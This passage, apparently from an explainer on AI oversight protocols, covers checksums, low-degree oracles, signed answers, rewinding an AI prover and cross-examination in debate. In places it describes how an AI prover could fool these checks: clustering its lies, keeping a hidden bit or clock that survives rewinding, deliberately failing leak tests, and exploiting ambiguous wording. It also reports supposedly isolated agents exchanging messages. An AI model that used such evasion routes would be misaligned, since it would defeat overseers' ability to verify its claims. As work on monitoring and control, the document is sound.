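For example, take a list of 100 yes-or-no answers, written as ones and zeros, and suppose a liar can change at most one. Two sums modulo 101 make a suitable checksum: the sum of the answers, and the sum of each answer multiplied by its position. Any two lists the liar could produce differ in at most two places. If they differ in one place, their plain sums differ. If they differ in two places and have the same plain sum, one answer has gone up by 1 and the other down by 1. The weighted sums then differ by the distance between the two positions, so the checksums still differ.

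Once the prover has sent the checksum, at most one list is both close to the true list and consistent with the checksum. That list may contain a few lies, but the prover can't switch to another. The argument version needs no checksums because the fingerprint already fixes the whole record.

### What the four theorems guarantee

The table gives the resources the verifier uses in the four theorems, leaving out constants, logarithmic factors, the length of each question and the security level of the cryptography. Here n is the length of the input, D is the depth of the circuit and d is the number of stages of questions. In the two versions that are sound against every prover, the error is at most 1/2^σ.

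| Assumption | Sound against | Verifier's time | Oracle queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust circuit, one stage | every prover | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | σ/ε |
| Robust circuit, d stages | every prover | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | σd/ε |
| Robust circuit, any number of stages | polynomial-time provers | 1/ε + n | 1/ε |
| Low-degree oracle | polynomial-time provers | n | 1 |

The honest prover runs in polynomial time in all four protocols, so they are doubly efficient. In the versions for robust circuits, the number of oracle queries the verifier makes depends on ε, not on how many the circuit makes. If a circuit tolerates 10% wrong answers, the verifier needs about as many queries to check a million answers as to check a thousand.

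Without cryptography, the verifier's computing time can still be long. The term εℓD grows with the number of questions, partly because a checksum that protects against more changes has to be longer. The verifier can shorten its computation by using a smaller ε, since a circuit that tolerates 10% wrong answers also tolerates 0.1%. However, reducing ε from 10% to 0.1% requires 100 times as many consultations. When a computer does the arithmetic and a lawyer answers the questions, the larger ε is usually better. Guan and colleagues have since found a more efficient protocol for robust computations that uses no cryptography but requires the verifier to save and restore the AI's state.

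### Low-degree oracles

With a low-degree oracle, the computation doesn't have to be robust, but the verifier must be able to query the oracle at any point in the field, including points that don't correspond to an ordinary question. One wrong answer then affects almost every point, as a false total does in sumcheck.

Suppose a database has ten records, numbered 0 to 9, and record z contains the number z² + 1. A computation looks up records 2, 3 and 4, and the correct answers are 5, 10 and 17. The prover describes these lookups with two polynomials modulo 101:

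- G(i) = i + 1 gives the number of the i-th record that the computation looks up.
- F(i) = i² + 2i + 2 gives the answer.

The prover commits to both polynomials, so it can't change them later. It then proves that the computation accepts if it asks the questions in G and receives the answers in F. The verifier still has to check whether the answers are true.

Suppose the prover gives the third answer as 19 instead of 17. If the protocol limits F to degree 2, the prover must use 2i² − i + 4, the only such polynomial with the values 5, 10 and 19. It agrees with the true polynomial only at 1 and 2. The verifier picks a random number, say 10, and the prover must reveal G(10) = 11 and F(10) = 194, which is 93 modulo 101. The verifier then queries the oracle at 11 and gets 122, which is 21 modulo 101. Because this doesn't match the prover's 93, the verifier rejects.

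If a circuit has S gates and the oracle has degree k, then F has degree at most Sk. A wrong answer goes unnoticed with probability at most Sk divided by the size of the field. With a billion gates, an oracle of degree 30 and a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, that bound is about one in 10²⁸. The commitments are secure only if a certain lattice problem is hard, so this protocol is also an argument.

In the example, the verifier asked for the value at 11, but the database has no record 11, so someone had to calculate the value from the polynomial. Every database has a low-degree extension, and for a database with a billion yes-or-no entries, the extension needs only 30 variables, each with degree at most 1. But a value at a new point generally depends on all billion entries. The organization that runs the database would have to do that calculation, and the verifier would have to trust the result. Chen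 and colleagues also suggest the web as a possible oracle, but someone would first have to save a fixed copy of it, because its contents keep changing.

Nobody can supply these values for a lawyer's polynomial like the one in the late-delivery example. Chen and colleagues describe the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn, but they leave such oracles as an open problem. For now, the low-degree result applies to databases and similar sources, not human judgement.

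### Is it reasonable to assume robustness?

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement when people supply the answers, because people make mistakes and a result that changes when a few answers change is "not very meaningful".

The argument has some force. Suppose a lawyer has a 1% chance of wrongly objecting to each good passage, independently of the others. If her client rejects a contract whenever she objects to anything, a perfect contract of 1,000 passages will pass only about once in 23,000 reviews.

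But this only shows that the rule is a poor way to find out whether a contract is safe. The client can still lose everything because of one clause, just as one malicious line can make a million-line program dangerous. Replacing the rule with a robust one, such as a majority vote over the passages, would make the AI's claim easy to check, but the claim would no longer be that the contract is safe. Robustness is much better suited to questions about overall quality, such as whether a translation is mostly accurate, than to questions about whether a rare but serious flaw exists.

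Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust. The overseer might rephrase each question, or put it to several people and take the majority answer. Suppose the client asks 101 lawyers about each of the 1,000 passages. If they all recognize the one bad clause, the AI has to misreport 51 verdicts to hide it. But those lies make up only about 0.05% of the 101,000 verdicts, compared with 0.1% when there was one lawyer. The overseer would need about 8,700 random checks to have a 99% chance of finding one.

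Repetition in a contract protects against the lawyers' slips because those are scattered, but an AI can put all its lies in one place. No method of adding redundancy can solve this problem efficiently for every oracle, because these protocols would then provide succinct arguments for all oracle computations, which Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved impossible. Redundancy might still work for particular kinds of task, and Chen and colleagues list a theory of when it does as an open question.

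Asking more people also helps less if they tend to make the same mistakes, as the nine language models in Kohli's test did. If most of the 101 lawyers overlook the same danger, the protocol confirms the wrong result.

An overseer also needs to know how robust a computation is before she can decide how many checks to make. She can work this out for a vote with a known margin, but in a long procedure a few early answers may decide which questions come later, and their effect can be hard to trace. If she assumes ε is 10%, she makes 20 checks. If wrong answers in just over 1% of the record can change the result, those checks will find one only about 18% of the time. Nobody has yet tested these protocols in practice, and Chen and colleagues say researchers still need to find out which realistic oversight tasks are robust.

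### Private data and signed answers

Sometimes an overseer has to check a claim about data that she isn't allowed to see. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) gives the example of a company whose AI has designed a drug. A prospective partner wants evidence that the molecule has the claimed properties, but the company wants to keep the molecule's structure secret. A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the claim is true.

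Spot checks involve few questions, but even one can reveal the secret. The partner can't ask a laboratory whether the molecule binds to its target without knowing what the molecule is.

Chiesa and colleagues prove that, for some oracle computations, no single-prover protocol can keep the secret, even if the verifier has time to repeat the whole computation. For example, a table might have a row for every possible molecule and a column for every test, with each result decided by a coin toss. The AI claims to know a molecule that passes all the tests. If no such molecule exists, a cheating AI can pick any molecule and send exactly the messages that an honest AI would send if that molecule had passed. The verifier can detect the lie only by looking up a result in that molecule's row, and to do that it must know the molecule. A verifier that reliably rejects false claims must therefore learn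 the secret molecule when the claim is true. The same difficulty affects debate if only one of the debaters knows the secret and the other is an efficient program.

Chiesa and colleagues avoid this problem by having the oracle sign its answers. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The laboratory signs each question together with its answer. The AI collects the signed answers and proves, without revealing them, that they make the computation accept and that every signature is valid. The verifier needs only the laboratory's public key and no further tests, because checking a signature is an ordinary calculation.

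The method also works when there is nothing to hide, and it requires neither an opposing AI nor a robust computation. In the contract with one bad clause, the AI would need the lawyer's signature on a statement that the clause is acceptable. She never signed one, so the AI would have to forge her signature. That should be infeasible for a prover with limited computing power, which makes one lie as hard to get past the verifier as 120.

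In exchange, the overseer has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and keep the key secret. The AI also needs a signature for every answer the computation uses, so it can no longer predict the lawyer's verdicts and have her confirm only a few. A database can sign a million answers with little computation, and many verifiers can rely on the same signatures, but the lawyer would have to review the whole contract to sign verdicts on all 1,000 passages.

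## An overseer who can rewind the AI

A classical prover remembers everything the verifier has asked, so it can make each answer consistent with its earlier ones. An overseer who controls the computer an AI runs on can save the AI's state and restore it later, which erases the AI's memory of what happened in between. Guan and colleagues use this difference to build a new kind of proof. It works for the robust computations described in the previous section, whose output stays the same when a small share of the oracle's answers are wrong, and it needs neither cryptography nor an opposing AI.

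### Asking each question from the same saved state

Suppose Lee, Patel and Rossi each need the main hall for a whole day, and an AI claims to have a timetable that fits all three into Monday and Tuesday. This is impossible, but the overseer has time to ask about only two of them. She asks which day Lee has, and the AI answers Monday. She asks about Rossi, and the AI, having just said Monday, answers Tuesday. Whichever two she asks about, the AI can give them different days.

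Suppose she saves the AI's state just after it makes the claim. She asks about Lee, restores the saved state, and then asks about Rossi. The AI can't tell whether she has already asked about anyone else, so its answer about Rossi can't depend on its answer about Lee. It has one fixed answer for each speaker, as if it had written the timetable down before she chose her questions. With three speakers and only two days, it must give at least two of them the same day.

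| Speakers she asks about | AI that remembers | AI restored before each question |
|---|---|---|
| Lee, then Patel | Monday, Tuesday | Monday, Tuesday |
| Patel, then Rossi | Monday, Tuesday | Tuesday, Monday |
| Lee, then Rossi | Monday, Tuesday | Monday, Monday |

If she picks the pair at random, she finds a clash with probability at least 1/3. If she repeats the test 20 times from the same saved state, the AI passes every time with probability at most (2/3)²⁰, or about 0.03%.

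In a rewindable interactive proof, the prover is a function that takes the claim and any sequence of verifier messages and returns a reply. The verifier can ask for the reply to any sequence, so it can return the prover to an earlier point and continue differently. The honest prover must convince the verifier of a true claim, and no such function may convince it of a false one except with small probability.

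This soundness still holds against provers with unlimited computing power, but only if the verifier can rewind them. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the saved state must also include the random numbers it will use.

Restoring one prover to an earlier state has much the same effect as questioning several provers that can't communicate, as police do with suspects in separate rooms. Guan and colleagues prove that the two methods can establish exactly the same claims. Without an oracle, both methods work for exactly the problems in NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and allows certificates of exponential length.

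Rewinding can be more efficient than using two provers. To imitate rewinding with two provers, the verifier asks the first prover all its questions, asks the second one of them at random, and rejects if their answers to that question differ. If the first prover adapts only one answer, the verifier will probably miss it. For a rewindable proof with 100 questions and an error of 1/3, the two-prover version is only guaranteed to have an error of at most 99.3%.

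### Spot checks without a fingerprint

Isolated provers don't overcome the oracle problem, because the theorem about NEXP also fails for some oracles. Guan and colleagues therefore keep the assumption of robustness that Chen and colleagues introduced. In the earlier protocols, a fingerprint or a set of checksums stopped the prover from changing its record of the computation after it saw the questions. Here rewinding does that:

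1. The AI runs the circuit and records the value of every gate, including the oracle's answers. It encodes the record as a longer string, using a code in which any two different records give strings that differ in many places.
2. The verifier checks that the string encodes a valid record with the claimed output. It reads only a few positions, and before each one it restores the AI to the moment when it had just fixed the string.
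3. The verifier picks about 1.8/ε of the oracle gates at random, where ε is the share of wrong answers that the output can survive. It recovers the recorded question and answer for each gate with the AI's help, and puts the questions to the oracle. It rejects if any answer differs.

The encoding is necessary because a false record might break the rules at only one gate, which a few random questions about the unencoded record would probably miss.

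A false claim can get through in three ways. The verifier may fail to notice that the record is invalid, it may recover a wrong value from the string, or its random sample may contain no wrong oracle answers. These have probabilities of at most 1/12, 1/12 and 1/6, so a false claim gets through with probability at most 1/3. If the verifier restores the AI to its starting state before each run, the runs are independent, and 26 of them reduce that probability to below 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion.

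The main theorem applies to any circuit whose questions to the oracle are short. The honest prover runs in time roughly proportional to the circuit's size. The table compares the resources the verifier needs with those needed in the earlier protocols, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. As before, n is the length of the input, ℓ the number of oracle gates, D the depth of the circuit and d the number of stages of questions. The length of the output is m, and in the first and last rows the error is at most 1/2^σ.

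| Method | Sound against | Verifier's time | Oracle queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksums | every prover | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | σd/ε |
| Fingerprint | polynomial-time provers | 1/ε + n | 1/ε |
| Rewinding | every prover that the verifier can rewind | σ(n + m + 1/ε) | σ/ε |

Rewinding removes the term εℓD, which is 10 million for a circuit with a million oracle gates, a depth of 100 and an ε of 10%. It also stops the number of consultations from growing with the number of stages.

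In exchange, the verifier must first process the whole circuit, which takes at least about as long as evaluating it once with the oracle's answers supplied. This is worthwhile if the verifier uses the same circuit many times, for example to check a model's answers throughout training. The verifier can skip this step if the circuit has a short, regular description.

### An experiment with handwritten digits

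Guan and colleagues tested the resource requirements on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Their oracle was a small classifier that receives only six of an image's nonzero pixels and identifies the correct digit 59.4% of the time when those pixels are chosen at random. Each circuit ran the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from one image and output whether more than half of the classifier's answers were a given digit.

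The circuits had between 2⁸ (256) and 2²⁶ (about 67 million) oracle gates. The researchers ran the protocol once for each of 50 images at nearly every size, with a soundness error of at most 2⁻⁴⁰. These are median costs, with times given as multiples of the time needed to evaluate the circuit directly:

| Oracle gates | Verifier's oracle queries | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|
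| 2⁸ | 76 | 6,976 | 4,809 |
| 2¹⁶ | 76 | 46 | 117 |
| 2²² | 76 | 1.17 | 61 |
| 2²⁶ | 80 | 0.12 | 59 |

The median number of queries stayed between 74 and 80 across all sizes because the circuits' robustness hardly changed, with a median ε between 0.30 and 0.32. If a false claim can succeed only when more than 31% of the recorded answers are wrong, 77 random checks miss every wrong answer with probability below 2⁻⁴¹, however many answers there are.

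The verifier became faster than direct evaluation at about seven million gates. The researchers had computed the classifier's answers in advance, and each lookup took less than a billionth of a second. With a slower oracle, the verifier would become faster at far fewer gates. If every answer required a person or a large model, the number of queries would matter far more than the arithmetic.

In a second experiment, on a computation without an oracle, the rewound prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast as the prover in Flock, the SNARG mentioned earlier. The rewound prover doesn't have to hash its record, and it can use a lower security level because the verifier sees every attempt.

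Both experiments measured the resources the protocol uses. The prover was an ordinary program that followed the protocol, so the experiments don't show whether a language model could learn to act as the prover. Guan and colleagues also chose images whose smallest circuits had an ε of at least 1/8, and they did not count the resources needed to save and restore the prover. With a large model, each restore means copying its state, and the protocol requires a restore before every question about the record.

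The most important limitation is that a simple majority vote needs no prover, as with the earlier vote on clear passages. If ε is 0.31, at least 81% of the classifier's answers are the right digit. A verifier could ask the classifier about 77 random sets of pixels, take the majority answer, and be wrong less than once in 100 million times. A prover would help with circuits that calculate further with the answers or use them to choose later questions, but the experiment included no such circuits.

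### Premises that rewinding leaves in place

Guan and colleagues give the example of training a language model to decide which laws a company has broken, based on hundreds of pages of records. To use their protocol, someone still has to describe the review as a circuit that specifies what to ask a legal expert and how her answers determine the result.

Their theorem also requires the result to be robust, but only for the input under review, whereas Chen and colleagues require it for every input. So a contract with 620 clear passages out of 1,000 qualifies under the majority rule, even though another contract with 501 does not. But the overseer still needs to know ε. And if one email can prove that the company broke the law, she has to check every answer, as she would for a contract with one bad clause.

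The verifier must also carry out its checks correctly. Software can handle the encoding and the arithmetic, but the expert's answers are human judgements. The theorem treats her as a fixed function, so her answer to a question doesn't depend on what she has already read. But an alarming email may change how she reads the next one, and the overseer can't restore her to an earlier state.

Rewinding also does not make the AI's answers true. In the earlier loan example, an AI might decide, before the overseer saves its state, to claim falsely that the largest customer's agreement runs until 2030. It will then repeat that date after every restore. The timetable test works because no fixed set of answers can pass every check, and most questions in ordinary language have no such test.

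### Storage outside the saved state

The guarantee fails if the AI can use storage that the overseer doesn't rewind. In the timetable example, a single bit is enough. The AI answers Monday if the bit is 0 and Tuesday if it is 1, and it flips the bit after each answer. It then passes every time, as it did when it remembered the conversation.

A clock could have the same effect, since an AI that knows when the overseer saved its state could answer "Monday" during the next minute and "Tuesday" after that. The overseer might also reveal the order by asking, "And which day does Rossi have?"

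A language model with no tools and no memory between conversations is fairly easy to isolate. Its reply depends on its weights, its random choices and the text so far, so the overseer can send the same text again with a different question at the end. If she uses the model through a company's service, she has to trust the company not to carry over anything else between requests.

An agent that can write files, use the web or send messages is much harder to isolate, because the overseer has to restore or block everything it could have changed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside evaluator's report on a hacking incident, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Those agents were not in a rewinding protocol, but if an overseer restored one agent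 to an earlier state, any message it had left with another running agent would remain.

The overseer could use the impossible timetable to look for such leaks. An AI with no outside storage passes each random test with probability at most 2/3, so 20 passes in a row would be strong evidence that information is getting through. Failures would be less informative, because an AI that wanted to hide a leak could fail on purpose.

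### Cross-examination in debate

Debate has a similar technique called cross-examination, in which one debater questions the other, who can't see its own earlier answers. In the version of debate described earlier, Alice writes out every gate of a computation and Bob points to a faulty one. If the computation is too long to write out, Bob can question copies of Alice restored to the same earlier state. Their answers commit her to a value for every gate, although the judge sees only a few.

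Rewinding also helps with ambiguous words. Suppose Alice argues that a contract's ten-day period for objections is long enough for the client to consult a lawyer, and that it ends before the first payment is due. The first claim is true only if "days" means working days, and the second only if it means calendar days. If Bob attacks either claim, Alice can choose the meaning that makes it true. But he can rewind her to a point before he revealed which claim he would attack, and ask what "days" means. Whichever answer she gives, he can attack the claim that needs the other meaning.

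Debate with cross-examination can settle every problem in NEXP, with any oracle, if both debaters play as well as possible. A lone overseer who can rewind the AI doesn't need an honest opponent, but she has to find the flaw with random questions, so she needs a robust computation, in which any successful lie involves many wrong answers. Debate doesn't need this robustness, because Bob looks for the flaw and shows it to the judge. Both methods fail if the AI being questioned can pass information between its restored copies.

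Cross-examination doesn't solve the obfuscated arguments problem, because Alice can commit to a long argument whose flaw Bob can't find. Prover-estimator debate was designed for that problem, but it has no cross-examination. UK AISI lists as an open question whether researchers can add cross-examination, or other techniques from proofs with several provers, without losing the protection against obfuscated arguments.
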